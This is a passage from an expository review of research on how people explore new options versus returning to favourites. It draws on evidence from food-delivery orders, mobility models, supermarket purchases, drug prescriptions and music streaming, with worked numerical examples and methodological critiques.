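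Part of the drop after the first visit could have a simpler explanation. Users may just learn from a friend's check-in that the restaurant exists, which those who have already visited know. The further decline between the first and second visits would be evidence against this, but it is about as large as the statistical error in the estimates.

Even if the whole effect is learning, it does not determine the sign of β. A friend's check-in raises the restaurant's expected value and reduces uncertainty about it. A diner with a positive uncertainty bonus would lose some of that bonus but could still go because of the higher expected value. A diner who dislikes uncertainty would have two reasons to go. The study shows that what diners know affects their choices, and that some rely on friends to explore for them.

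### Exploration in models of movement

Researchers who study movement in cities use "exploration" in a different sense. In their models, a person explores whenever they go to a place they have not visited before, whatever the reason. The standard example is the exploration and preferential return model, which *Modeling the scaling properties of human mobility* (2010) introduced. If someone has visited S different places so far, the chance that their next move takes them somewhere new is

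P(new) = ρ × S^(−γ)

The parameter ρ sets how much the person explores overall, and γ sets how quickly exploration declines as they visit more distinct places. When not exploring, the person returns to an old place, chosen with probability proportional to the number of earlier visits. They are therefore twice as likely to return to a place with ten past visits as to one with five.

With ρ = 0.6 and γ = 0.22, the chance that the next move is to a new place is 60% after visiting one place, 36% after ten different places and 22% after a hundred. On average, it takes about 23 moves to visit ten different places and 376 to visit a hundred.

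These models describe how often people go somewhere new, but the formula has no term for what a person expects from a place, how sure they are or whether they enjoyed it. *Human Mobility* (2017), a review of the field, explains that the model generates each new place by drawing a distance at random, with many short trips and a few very long ones. A first visit to a dentist counts as much as a first visit to a restaurant. As in order logs, habit or old favourites could produce the falling curve without any learning.

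The rule for returning has also been criticized in *The Effect of Recency to Human Mobility* (2015) because it tends to make the first place a person visits their most visited one, which is implausible. In phone call records and check-ins, people were strongly inclined to return to places they had visited recently, even after accounting for how often they had been there.

People also drop places as they adopt new ones. *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* (2016) found that a person regularly visits about 25 places at any given time. This number stays roughly constant while the places change. The original model reproduces the number but not the turnover, because it counts every past visit to a place, however old. The researchers therefore proposed a version in which only visits from the last 200 days affect where a person returns. Someone might stop going to a restaurant because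 they found a better one, but also because they tired of it, changed jobs or moved house.

Napoli and colleagues later tested the original model on 1.5 million phone users in 11 American metropolitan areas, with records from October 2016 to March 2017. Their main results come from 51,648 users in the Boston area. For each person, they compared the actual number of moves before the next new place with the model's prediction, which is 1/P(new) on average. The model matched the average across users well, but its errors for many individuals were larger than chance would explain.

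One reason is that people explore in bursts. Suppose one person goes somewhere new on every fourth move, and another visits five new places in a row and then makes 15 return visits. Both explore on a quarter of their moves, but the model spreads exploration out at random, so it fits the second person poorly. In Boston, museums, shops and coffee shops were relatively common in these bursts. The bursts could come from a deliberate search for good places or from a day out.

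Unbroken runs of return visits to the same place were common at homes and workplaces but uncommon at restaurants and coffee shops. Satiation might explain this, but so might the fact that people usually go home or to work between meals.

Income was the social characteristic most strongly linked to how well the model fitted, with a worse fit for people from poorer neighbourhoods. Napoli and colleagues suggest that the model best describes people with the time and money to explore. The sample also leans towards such people, because the researchers excluded the fifth of users who had visited the fewest different places. A diner who rarely tries new restaurants may be curious about them but unable to afford a disappointing meal.

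## Supermarket purchases and models of brand learning

Supermarket records cover many purchases of the same kind of product by the same person, so researchers can use them to see how willing people are to switch after finding a favourite. In 2017, Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and three colleagues from dunnhumby, a company that analyses customer data for retailers, studied purchases by more than 280,000 shoppers over almost five years.

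Riefer and colleagues looked at streaks, in which a shopper kept buying one product. The longer a streak had lasted, the less likely the shopper was to buy an alternative next. Coupons for alternatives also appealed more to shoppers who had recently started a streak than to those far into one. The researchers describe a switch as exploration, but a shopper may switch for reasons other than learning, such as returning to a brand they know well or buying for someone else in the household.

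*New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017), a press release from University College London, reports that, across six very different products, people who switched often when buying one tended to do so when buying the others. Each person's overall rate of switching was also stable over the years, which led Riefer to suggest that shoppers have "exploration personalities".

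### Why the streaks seem to contradict an uncertainty bonus

Riefer and colleagues found that the longer supermarket shoppers had kept choosing the same option, the less likely they were to try another. Laboratory tasks where the payoffs change over time suggest the opposite, because people in those tasks tend to explore more when they are more uncertain about which option is best. Someone who keeps choosing one option learns nothing new about the others, which may have improved in the meantime, so their uncertainty about the others and their interest in trying them should both grow during a streak.

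Suppose a shopper's favourite coffee is worth exactly 4.2 points of enjoyment, and an alternative has an expected value of 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the shopper adds an uncertainty bonus of half the standard deviation (β = 0.5), the alternative scores 4.15 and the shopper stays with the favourite. But if the alternative may be changing over time, and its variance therefore grows by 0.01 with each purchase of the favourite, its score exceeds the favourite's after eight purchases and reaches 4.25 after 16.

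This argument assumes that the alternatives change. If they stay the same, so does the shopper's uncertainty about them, and the theory does not predict more switching. An ideal learner in a stable market would try several brands early, settle on one and then rarely switch. Supermarket prices and recipes do change, and new products appear, but many groceries are probably much more stable than the payoffs in those laboratory tasks. The streaks therefore contradict uncertainty-driven exploration only where shoppers have reason to think the alternatives may have changed.

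### Preferences that follow choices

Riefer and colleagues explain the streaks by proposing that people shift their preferences to agree with their past choices, a process the researchers call coherency maximisation. A shopper can come to like whatever they have been buying, whereas a participant in a laboratory task can't decide that a losing slot machine pays well. Each purchase of a product would therefore make the shopper more likely to buy it again, even if it was no better than its rivals to begin with.

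*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* turns this idea into a formal model. The model places products and preferences in the same space, whose dimensions are attributes such as sweetness. Each choice moves a person's preference towards what they chose and away from what they rejected. In a simulation, strong preferences developed without feedback about whether the choices had been good. In an accompanying experiment, people's preferences shifted as the model predicts.

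As a simplified example, suppose a shopper's ideal sweetness for a soft drink is 5 on a ten-point scale, and the shop sells one drink rated 4 and another rated 7. The shopper would normally buy the first, which is closer to the ideal, but buys the second because it is on offer. If each purchase moves the ideal a fifth of the way towards the chosen drink, the ideal rises to 5.4 after one purchase and 5.72 after two. The sweeter drink is now closer, so the shopper keeps buying it after the offer ends.

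The coupon result fits this account because preferences have had little time to shift early in a streak. In Research Live's *When people are willing to try new products*, Love says companies should approach customers who have just ended a long streak and not spend money on those well into one.

### Long streaks as a sign of settled taste

People may also have long streaks because they have found something they like. Suppose that in half of all streaks the shopper loves the brand and has a 5% chance of abandoning it at each purchase, while in the other half the shopper merely tolerates the brand and has a 30% chance. The average rate of switching starts at 17.5%. Most streaks with tolerated brands soon end, so the average falls to about 9.5% after five more purchases and 6.1% after ten, although nobody's preferences have changed. This would also explain the coupon result, because shoppers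 early in a streak are more likely to be buying a brand they merely tolerate and are easily tempted away.

Riefer reports that the trends occur while each person's overall rate of switching stays stable, which counts against explaining them only by differences between people. But a person may love one brand of coffee and merely tolerate another, and their long streaks would then mostly involve the coffee they love. Separating habit from stable taste is statistically difficult even with purchase histories this long.

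A blind tasting at the beginning and end of a streak would provide better evidence. If the shopper has learned which coffee they like, their enjoyment of it should stay about the same while their expectations become more accurate. If their preferences have shifted to agree with their choices, they should enjoy the coffee more than at first. Familiarity can also make people like a taste more, so the comparison would need a group who drank the coffee as often without choosing it.

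### Learning about a brand by Bayes' rule

Economists and marketing researchers have a well-developed account of how a taste becomes settled. In a structural learning model, the shopper has a belief about each brand's quality, updates it after each use by Bayes' rule, and chooses the next purchase accordingly. The formula for a single noodle meal extends to repeated use. If m is again the initial expectation, σ₀ its uncertainty and s the variation between uses, then after N uses with an average outcome of r̄ the belief has mean and variance

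V = (s² × m + N × σ₀² × r̄) / (s² + N × σ₀²)

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + N/s²)

Suppose a shopper expects a detergent to be worth 4.0, σ₀ and s are both 0.6, and the first three packs average 4.6. The shopper's expectation then rises to 4.45, and the uncertainty falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

This kind of learning can make shoppers less likely to switch brands as a streak continues. In this example, a first pack that is one point worse than expected lowers the shopper's opinion by 0.5 points, but the same disappointment after 20 packs lowers it by less than 0.05. The shopper is right to react less after more packs, so a single bad pack is much less likely to end a long streak than a short one.

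Erdem and Keane (1996), in *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, applied this approach to purchases of laundry detergent. Shoppers in their models learn about brands from using them and from advertising. In one version, shoppers consider only the next purchase, while in the other they also look ahead and may try a brand they are unsure about in order to choose better later. The researcher sees which brands a household bought but not how well they cleaned, so Erdem and Keane simulated many possible sequences of experiences and averaged the probability of the observed purchases across them.

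Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching (2017), in *A Heuristic Approach to Explore*, cite the study as evidence that shoppers are risk-averse and that forward-looking models fit purchases better than models in which shoppers ignore the future. *Learning Models*, a 2013 review of this literature, credits Erdem and Keane with combining the value of information and brand loyalty in one model.

A better fit is only indirect evidence that households buy detergent in order to learn. It also makes sense for a shopper who ignores the future to try a new brand if she expects it to be good, perhaps because of its advertising, and the researcher has to infer that expectation from the same purchases. Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching also point out that the discount factor, which determines how much shoppers care about later purchases, is hard to estimate, so researchers usually set it from prevailing interest rates.

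### Risk aversion against the value of information

Uncertainty about a brand discourages a forward-looking, risk-averse shopper from trying it, because the brand may turn out badly. It also encourages trial, because the shopper learns more from the experience when the brand is uncertain.

These models often describe risk aversion with an exponential utility function, −exp(−r × x), where x is the outcome and r measures the shopper's aversion to risk. If beliefs are normally distributed, the shopper in effect subtracts (r/2) × σ² from a brand's expected value, where σ is the standard deviation of the belief. In the restaurant example, the diner expected to lose 0.2 points by trying the untried restaurant B. With r = 1 and σ = 0.6 for B, the diner also subtracts 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 for the risk, which brings the total to 0.38. If each later order still gains about 0.153 points, the diner now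 needs three later orders to make up for the trial instead of two.

Risk aversion also lengthens streaks. Each use of a brand reduces the shopper's uncertainty about it, so the deduction for risk shrinks, while unfamiliar brands keep their full deduction. Even an experience exactly as good as expected makes the familiar brand more attractive. A risk-averse shopper could therefore show the supermarket pattern without any change in what they enjoy.

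### Prescriptions for ulcer drugs

Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, estimated both effects for patients who took anti-ulcer drugs. Their data came from a 10% sample of patients aged 15 to 85 in the Rome area between 1990 and 1992. They excluded patients who appeared in the first months, since many had probably begun treatment earlier. This left 34,972 patients with 98,634 prescriptions, an average of 2.8 each, though 54% of patients received only one.

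The model treats doctor and patient as a single decision-maker who doesn't know how well each drug will suit the patient. It separates a drug's effect on symptoms from its effect on the chance of recovery. It also allows for four types of patient, whom the doctor can tell apart at the first visit.

According to the estimates, patients learned quickly. For a patient with a mild condition, one prescription of ranitidine, the market leader, reduced the variance of the patient's belief about its symptom relief from 2.48 to 0.70. By the updating formula, a second would reduce it only to about 0.41.

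The estimated risk aversion was r = 0.99, so the first prescription reduced the deduction for risk by about 0.88 units of symptom relief. For these patients, the average difference between ranitidine and famotidine, a rival drug, was about 0.45 units. Having taken a drug once could thus outweigh a typical difference between drugs. Patients usually stayed with the same drug, with repeat rates of 94% for ranitidine and 75% for a group of smaller drugs.

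Crawford and Shum infer risk aversion from this persistence. They assume that initial beliefs are correct on average, so a first experience should raise expectations about as often as it lowers them. Without risk aversion, patients should then be no more likely, on average, to choose a drug after taking it once than before. They were much more likely to do so. But a doctor who repeats the last prescription would also make patients appear risk-averse, and the prescription data contain too little information about individual doctors to rule this out.

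The evidence for deliberate experimentation is weaker. Among patients with eight prescriptions, 10.0% switched at the second, 8.8% at the third and 3.1% at the fourth, after which switching became more common again. Crawford and Shum suggest that the early switches reflect experimentation, when patients know least, and the later ones reflect what patients have learned, though they call this pattern only suggestive. But they also estimate that the first prescription resolves over two-thirds of the uncertainty, so many patients who switched at the second may instead have done so because they had learned that the first drug didn't suit them.

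The researchers also simulated making patients stay on their first drug, which lowered average utility by about 6%. That loss reflects the value of being able to switch for any reason, including to escape a drug that doesn't work, so the value of trying a drug just to learn about it may be much smaller. Removing the doctor's initial diagnosis reduced utility by about 11%.

In another simulation, patients knew from the start how well each drug suited them. They had no reason to experiment, yet the average number of different drugs they took rose from 1.4 to 1.9, and ranitidine's market share fell from 60% to 22%. Uncertainty therefore seems to have reduced variety overall, as it would if risk aversion outweighed the value of information. The comparison is imperfect, because a few very long treatments raised the average length in this simulation from 4.8 to 8.8 prescriptions, which gave patients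 more chances to change drugs.

Ulcer patients may avoid uncertainty more than grocery shoppers do, because a bad ulcer drug means weeks of pain, while a bad packet of biscuits does little harm. The result therefore doesn't establish the sign of β for groceries. It shows how people who understand the value of information could still avoid what they don't know. Schulz and colleagues concluded that Deliveroo customers, by contrast, were drawn to uncertainty.

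### Simpler rules for deciding what to try

A fully forward-looking shopper would have to consider every sequence of purchases and experiences that might follow. Researchers struggle to compute this even approximately, and few people could do it while shopping. Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching propose a simpler rule, the myopic value of perfect information. The shopper estimates how much better the next choice would be, on average, if they knew a brand's true quality, and adds that amount to the brand's immediate value.

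In their example, brand A is worth 100 or 50 with equal probability, and brand B is worth 260 with 20% probability and 25 otherwise. A is worth more on average, 75 compared with 72, so a shopper who ignores the future buys A. Learning about A is useful only if it turns out to be worth 50, since the shopper would then switch to B and gain 22. That happens half the time, so the information is worth 11. Learning about B is useful only if it turns out to be worth 260, which is 185 more than A's average, so the information is worth 20% of 185, or 37. A shopper who adds the value of information to each average gets 86 for A and 109 for B, and so tries B. A shopper who planned fully for two purchases would do the same.

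The rule counts the gain from information only once, however many purchases follow. For the diner choosing between A at 4.2 and B at 4.0, it adds 0.153 to B and nothing to A, whose value is already known. B's total of about 4.15 is still below 4.2, so the diner stays with A even if there are ten more dinners to come. People who follow this rule would explore, but less than they should when they buy something often.

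Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching tested the rule in simulations with an old brand and a new one that was twice as good. The table shows the results when shoppers initially expected the new brand to be slightly worse. The index rule, a more demanding alternative, scores each brand by planning ahead for that brand separately.

| Rule | Computing time per decision (seconds, approximate) | Total payoff, risk-neutral | Total payoff, risk-averse (r = 0.9) |
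|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.0000001 | 11.4 | 3.2 |
| Learning, but ignoring the future | 0.0001 | 14.6 | 3.4 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.001 | 17.1 | 4.7 |
| Index rule | 10 | 18.0 | 5.9 |

The simpler rule captured most of the benefit of planning ahead for risk-neutral shoppers, but only about half for risk-averse shoppers. The new brand was better in these simulations, which favours any rule that encourages trial. Computing time is also only a rough guide to mental effort.

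When a shopper's favourite brand goes on sale, information about its rivals is less likely to change the next purchase, so it becomes less valuable. The rule therefore predicts that the sale will change the rivals' market shares relative to one another, whereas in the standard learning models it would take customers from all of them in the same proportion.

Shahrokhi Tehrani and Ching also applied the rule to nappy purchases by 131 American households, a sample of people likely to plan ahead. The households had no recorded nappy purchases in the first 30 weeks of the data, so many were probably first-time parents. They then bought nappies at least five times and never bought a shop's own brand. The 2024 version of *A Heuristic Approach to Explore* reports that the simple rule fitted these purchases about as well as the index rule and a near-optimal model. The rule is a useful shortcut for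 researchers, but because three such different procedures fit about equally well, researchers can't tell from the purchases which one parents use.

### Carrying beliefs into a new situation

The models so far treat each product category separately, but someone who has used a company's washing powder for years already knows something about its new dishwasher tablets. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (Khosravi, Kleiman-Weiner and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies this kind of transfer in a laboratory task. Participants repeatedly chose among three fictitious airlines on a series of routes and saw whether each flight was on time. Each airline's punctuality varied by route, but some airlines tended to be more punctual overall.

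Participants started with better airlines on later routes, so they seemed to carry over what they had learned. Khosravi and colleagues compared the participants' choices with several models. In one, travellers start afresh on each route. In another, they learn how each airline's performance varies between routes and take all their remaining uncertainty into account when planning. Other models simplify this by representing the uncertainty with a few random draws.

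The version with a single draw fitted best. A traveller who has seen an airline perform very well on one route and poorly on another would pick one plausible view, perhaps that the airline is usually punctual, and plan as if it were correct. Another traveller with the same experience might pick a more pessimistic view. The fit worsened as the number of draws increased, and the models needed more decision noise to match people's choices. Some behaviour that would look like noise under full planning may therefore come from people simplifying their uncertainty.

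In a supermarket, this kind of transfer would make a first purchase a poor indicator of what the shopper knows. Someone who buys a familiar company's dishwasher tablets for the first time may be fairly sure of liking them, while someone new to the company may have little idea. A purchase log for dishwasher tablets alone would record both as first purchases.

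## Music streaming histories

Trying a song takes a subscriber a few minutes at most, and people replay songs far more often than they return to a restaurant. Streaming histories can therefore show how often listeners try new music and what they do with it afterwards.

*The Dynamics of Exploration on Spotify* (Mok, Way and colleagues, 2022) analyzes more than 8 billion plays by 100,000 paying Spotify users in the United States from 2016 to 2019. All were aged 18 to 65 at the start and remained active subscribers every month. The study ignores plays shorter than 30 seconds and measures exploration in two ways. A discovery is the first play of a track in a user's history. Weekly turnover is the share of a week's plays that go to tracks the user did not play the week before.

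For example, a listener might make 200 plays in a week: 20 of tracks they had never played, 100 of old tracks they had not played the previous week, and 80 of tracks they had also played that week. Their discovery rate is 10% and their turnover is 60%. A Christmas song that the listener plays only in December adds to turnover each year but counts as a discovery only once.

Mok and colleagues call a play "programmed" if Spotify determined what came next, as on its radio stations and curated playlists, and "organic" if the user or another user chose it, for instance by searching for a song. Their overall discovery and turnover figures combine the two, so both measures include songs the listener did not pick.

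### Age and old songs

Younger listeners explored less. Users aged 18 to 24 played 16 different tracks per 100 plays, compared with about 25 among those over 35. Younger listeners also had lower weekly turnover, replayed their favourites more, and adopted new favourites faster. On average, 90% of the youngest group's most-played tracks reached that status within 230 days of discovery, compared with 475 days for the oldest group.

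The age difference in discovery came from older music. When Mok and colleagues counted only tracks released since 2014, which listeners are more likely to be hearing for the first time, the difference nearly disappeared. Many of the older group's discoveries were probably music they already knew, since a 55-year-old who streams a 1970s album for the first time may have owned it on vinyl. Christmas music, for example, made up 6.6% of the oldest group's discoveries in December and 2.8% of the youngest group's, though few people in their late fifties are hearing Christmas classics for the first time.

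The same problem complicates the interpretation of how discovery changed over time. After the first year, users made a stable number of discoveries each week, except that they discovered fewer and fewer older tracks. Mok and colleagues suggest that old music was gradually becoming stale. Listeners may also have been running out of old favourites that they had not yet streamed.

Users who joined Spotify earlier had higher discovery rates than those who joined later (the correlation between joining year and discovery rate was −0.28), although theories of exploration predict that people explore less as they gain experience. Early users may have been keener on music. New releases also keep giving experienced listeners unfamiliar songs, so uncertainty need not run out as it would in a town with a fixed set of restaurants.

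### Bursts of discovery

Mok and colleagues also measured how steadily people discover music. For each user, they calculated the discovery rate in every active week and then the interquartile range of those rates, which is the spread of the middle half. A user whose discovery rate is 10% every week has a range of zero, while one who alternates between 0% and 20% has the same average but a range of 20 percentage points.

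Some spread in discovery rates would arise by chance, so the researchers compared each history with a shuffled version. They kept the time of every play but randomly reassigned the tracks among those times. A listener might play songs A, B, C and D in one week and A, A, B and B in the next, giving discovery rates of 100% and 0%. One possible shuffle is A, B, A, C followed by B, D, A, B, which gives 75% and 25%. Both versions contain the same eight plays, so only the order can explain the difference.

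| Age group | Median spread of weekly discovery rates | Median spread after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 25–34 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 35–44 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 45–54 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 55–64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Only 12% of users had a smaller spread than their own shuffled history. The gap was larger for turnover, with medians of 0.18 to 0.20 in the real histories and 0.06 to 0.08 in the shuffled ones. Weeks with many discoveries also tended to follow one another.

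The test rules out that discoveries bunch together only because users listen more in some weeks or because they play a certain number of different songs overall. It does not show why the order matters. A listener could make many discoveries one week because a friend made a playlist for a road trip, and few the next because a new album was on repeat. A gradual decline in discovery over the four years would also make neighbouring weeks similar. The bursts of new places among phone users in Boston were just as hard to interpret.

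### New songs and varied songs

Listeners who try many new songs may still have narrow tastes. Mok and colleagues give the example of someone who listens only to film soundtracks but keeps finding new ones. They measured diversity by placing tracks in a 40-dimensional space, where songs that often appear in the same playlists are close together. A user's listening is diverse if it spreads widely over this space. Weekly turnover and diversity had a correlation of only 0.15, so each explains about 2% of the variance in the other. Younger listeners explored less but listened more diversely, at least in the later years.

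This matters because a new soundtrack may hold little uncertainty for that listener, yet it counts as one discovery, just as a less familiar kind of song does. In the formula for learning about one restaurant from another, experience with a similar option multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ²K, where ρ is the correlation between the two options. If the listener knows a composer's work so well that K is close to 1, and a new score has a correlation of 0.9 with it, the listener's uncertainty about the score, measured as a standard deviation, is about 44% of what it would be without that experience. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be over 99%.

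### Friends with similar habits

People also find music through friends. Di Bona, Ubaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Social interactions affect discovery processes*, studied 4,836 connected users of Last.fm, a service that logs what its members play, and 335 million of their plays. They measured how quickly each person found new artists with Heaps' law, which relates the number of different artists, D, to the number of plays, t:

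D(t) ∝ t^h

A listener with a higher h discovers new artists faster. The average h was about 0.64, which, by the researchers' method of estimating h, corresponds to around 360 different artists after 10,000 plays. An h of 0.54 corresponds to about 145.

Di Bona and colleagues found that users with high discovery rates tended to have friends with high discovery rates. The correlation was 0.31, and it disappeared when the researchers randomly rewired the friendships. They conclude that friends influence how much people explore, but they also describe the correlation as a sign of homophily, the tendency of similar people to become friends. Rewiring can't distinguish influence from homophily, because it would remove a correlation produced by either.

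They then simulated listeners who all followed the same rules and sometimes took up artists from their friends. These listeners developed different discovery rates. Friends' rates correlated at 0.21, and this correlation fell sharply when the researchers removed contact between friends. Influence alone could therefore produce much of the pattern. However, real listeners probably differed to begin with, and the simulation leaves out recommender systems, which may give similar suggestions to friends with similar tastes.

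The earlier *Temporal influence over the Last.fm social network* (2013) uses timing to get closer to cause and effect. It compares when friends listened to the same music with when random pairs of users did, and concludes that influence exists beyond homophily. But friends may also go to the same concert and play the band's songs afterwards, which random pairs rarely do. The birthday method in the Shanghai restaurant study deals with such shared events more convincingly.

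*Link Me Baby One More Time* (2024) examines songs that Spotify users sent each other as links. Recipients were more likely to take up a new artist if the song suited their taste, if they were close to the sender, and if the artist was popular among their connections. All three are reasons to expect to like the artist, so, as with friends' restaurant check-ins, the result does not show whether people seek uncertainty or avoid it.

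### The first songs in an unfamiliar genre

*Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) includes a direct question about wanting to explore, which most studies of consumption records lack. In a survey, 4,070 users of the streaming service Deezer rated, from 1 to 5, how far unfamiliar musical styles intrigued them and made them want to find out more. The paper compares these answers with each user's listening in 2022. It sorts tracks into 128 clusters, which roughly correspond to genres, and treats a cluster as new if the user had not played it during an initial six months.

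In the following week, users who gave the lowest rating entered about 7 new clusters on average, while those who gave a 4 entered about 8.5. Stated curiosity predicted very little of what people did, with a correlation of only 0.06 across all users, although a single week is a noisy measure of someone's habits, which would weaken any correlation.

Listeners usually entered a new cluster through popular tracks that were not very typical of it. Over their first ten tracks, they moved towards less popular and more typical music. People with more interest in unfamiliar styles started with slightly less popular tracks.

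Random listening would also start with hits, so this pattern isn't necessarily a cautious strategy of trying the safest songs first. For example, if a cluster has one hit with 1,000 plays and nine other tracks with 100 plays each, a newcomer whose chance of hearing a track is proportional to its plays would hear the hit first 53% of the time. Moscati and colleagues measured popularity as the logarithm of a track's plays. On that scale, the newcomer's first track would be on average 20% more popular than the average track in the cluster, compared with about 26% in the real data. The second new track would be only 8% more popular, because it can't be the hit if the newcomer has already heard it. The move towards more typical music could have the same cause if hits tend to be less typical of their genre.

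Moscati and colleagues also excluded any track that a user played only once during the year, because they wanted to study how people become familiar with music. This removed some of the clearest examples of people finding out whether they like something, such as when someone tries a jazz song, dislikes it and never plays it again.

### When an extra song costs nothing

Streaming subscribers can try new songs without paying extra for each one, as people who buy music must. Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg (2018) used this difference in *Changing Their Tune* to study how cost affects discovery. Their data came from a service that records what members play across many programs and devices, so a song someone had already played in iTunes would not look new when they first streamed it on Spotify.

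"Changing Their Tune" (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) compared 507 people who started using Spotify with similar people who did not, and measured how much more the adopters' listening changed over the same period. Six months to a year after adoption, the adopters were playing 49% more music in total. They also discovered more new music, and played the average new song less often than before but their best discoveries more.

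These results fit the theory that people explore more when trials are cheaper, but they could also occur if people had no interest in learning. A buyer pays only for songs they expect to enjoy a lot, while a subscriber will also play songs they expect to enjoy a little, and probably won't repeat those as often. The best discovery should also improve when people try more songs. If enjoyment of new songs varies around 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the best of five random songs would average about 4.70 and the best of twenty about 5.12. It would be stronger evidence of exploration if, among songs they expected to enjoy equally, listeners shifted towards those whose value they were less sure of.

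People also chose when to join Spotify. Some may have subscribed because they had recently become more interested in music, and matching on past listening would not fully remove this difference. New subscribers gained Spotify's playlists and recommendations as well as the lower cost. Everyone in the sample had joined the tracking service, which offers music recommendations, so they may have been keener than most people to discover music. But they averaged about three hours of listening a day, close to the American average.

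### Interest over repeated plays

*Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) examines what happens after a song is no longer new. The three Deezer researchers tracked 124 songs from seven albums for two months after their release in November 2021. They limited the sample to the 125,000 users who had encountered at least one of the songs 40 times, and counted an encounter as listening if the user let the song play for at least 30 seconds.

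The probability of listening rose over the first encounters and then fell. Psychologists have long studied this pattern as part of the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more simply because they encounter it repeatedly, until they have had too much of it. The researchers fitted a curve to the probability of listening at encounter x:

P(listen) = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)

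where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The curve peaks at x = 0.0048 / (2 × 0.0002) = 12. But it rises very little, from 78.9% at the second encounter to 79.5% at the twelfth, and then falls to 74.8% at the fortieth. Sguerra and colleagues note that the formula doesn't capture the shape exactly, so the early rise may be steeper than this. For songs from 30 classic rock albums, which most users presumably knew already, interest only declined.

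Listeners aged 21 or under started with less interest in the new songs than older listeners, and their interest rose and fell more sharply. Sguerra and colleagues interpret this as a sign that younger listeners are more willing to take risks with new music. This need not conflict with the Spotify result that younger people explore less, because that age gap disappeared for recent releases.

Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016) report in *Modeling User Consumption Sequences* that the gaps between someone's uses of an item grow longer before they abandon it. Both this pattern and the decline after the peak look like satiation, or boredom, but a simple model without boredom produced the same lengthening gaps.

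This can happen because researchers look backwards from the last play. Suppose a listener chooses each song by copying one of their last 20 plays at random, and occasionally adds something new. A song that fills five of those 20 places has a one-in-four chance of being next, compared with one in twenty for a song that fills only one. The number of places a song fills changes by at most one with each play, so it must become rare before it disappears. Its last few plays therefore tend to be far apart, even though the listener likes it as much as ever.

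### Finding a taste or forming one

In the models of exploration so far, a song has a fixed value to the listener, and playing it reveals that value. The rise in interest on Deezer raises the possibility that repeated plays make people like a song more. If so, the first play begins to create the value the listener is trying to discover.

The Deezer data can't settle this, because they include only people who reached 40 encounters. Suppose 100 people try a new song that half will turn out to love and half to dislike. At first nobody knows which group they are in, so all are lukewarm. After a few plays, the 50 who dislike it stop listening, and the other 50 grow more enthusiastic as they become sure they love it. A researcher who keeps only those with 40 encounters would see interest rise, although nobody's taste has changed. Sguerra and colleagues acknowledge that their users were mostly fans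 of the artists. They also excluded the first play from their analysis, since people may play a song once out of curiosity.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by deciding who hears a song and how often. If tastes are fixed and people's expectations are accurate on average, pleasant surprises and disappointments should cancel out, so average liking across all participants should stay the same. If exposure creates liking, the average should rise. The laboratory evidence that Sguerra and colleagues review is mixed. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking rose and then fell overall, but found the reverse for sounds. Another review counted 50 of 57 music studies as compatible with a rise and fall, but that count includes studies that found only the rise or only the fall.

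How long a listener should persist with a song depends on whether its value to them is fixed or grows with exposure. If it is fixed, a few plays may be enough to judge the song. If it grows, someone who gives up after one play may miss a song they would have come to love. In that case, the subscribers studied by Datta and colleagues, who played the average new song less often than before, may have abandoned some songs too early.

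Exposure also differs from the process that Riefer and colleagues proposed for supermarket shoppers, in which people adjust their preferences to match their choices. Streaming data could help separate the two, because Spotify's records distinguish songs that users chose from songs that Spotify chose for them. If choosing matters, liking should grow more after chosen plays than after the same number of programmed plays, provided that both sets of songs were equally appealing at the start.

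### Whether listeners prefer uncertain songs

None of these streaming studies sets out to test for an uncertainty bonus. They count new tracks, artists or genres, but listeners may know almost nothing about a new item or, if it is the latest single by a favourite band, have a good idea of what to expect. *User Exploration and Exploitation Behavior Under the Influence of Real-time Interactions* (2025) takes the same approach to live broadcasts, defining exploration as watching a broadcaster for the first time. Moscati and colleagues come closest to measuring a motive, but being intrigued by unfamiliar styles could reflect a liking for novelty as easily as a wish to resolve uncertainty.

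A streaming company could run a better test with data it probably already has. It would need to predict how much each listener will like a song and estimate how uncertain the listener is about it, perhaps from how much similar music they have played. Among unplayed songs with the same predicted liking, listeners with an uncertainty bonus should choose the ones they are more uncertain about. The analysis would have to use only songs that people chose for themselves, and would need a record of what else was on the screen at the time. It should also compare songs that are equally new to the listener, to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of novelty.

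## Other processes that leave the same traces

Suppose a diner picks at random among ten restaurants every time and remembers nothing about earlier meals. The first order is always from a new restaurant. On order n, the chance of a new one is

P(new) = 0.9^(n−1)

which is 90% on the second order, 39% on the tenth and 14% on the twentieth. Theories of exploration predict this kind of decline because people learn, but this diner has learned nothing and is just running out of places to try. A complete order history would not help, because these really are first orders, unlike the old favourites that look new when the data begin too late.

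The size of the effect depends on how many restaurants the diner considers. Someone choosing at random from all 155 restaurants in an average Deliveroo city has a 96% chance of picking a new one on the eighth order, compared with 48% for someone choosing from ten. An analyst who knows this number can compare the share of orders that go to untried restaurants with the share of restaurants that are still untried. If diners choose at random, the two shares are equal on average. If diners order from new places 15% of the time when 39% of their options are untried, they are not choosing at random.

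Customers who try new restaurants less often than they would by choosing at random may still not be learning. A customer might place half their orders with one favourite, spread the rest evenly over ten other restaurants and never change their mind about any of them. On the tenth order, this customer would pick a new restaurant about 32% of the time, although about 57% of the eleven would still be untried.

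To detect learning in food-delivery orders, the analyst has to know how each meal turned out and compare good and bad orders from the same restaurant, since people with fixed tastes also return less often to restaurants they dislike. Late deliveries are useful because a delay caused by a rider's flat tire is unrelated to the customer's taste in food. But a pure exploiter would also stay away after a late delivery, so this response alone is not evidence of exploration.

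### Who comes back

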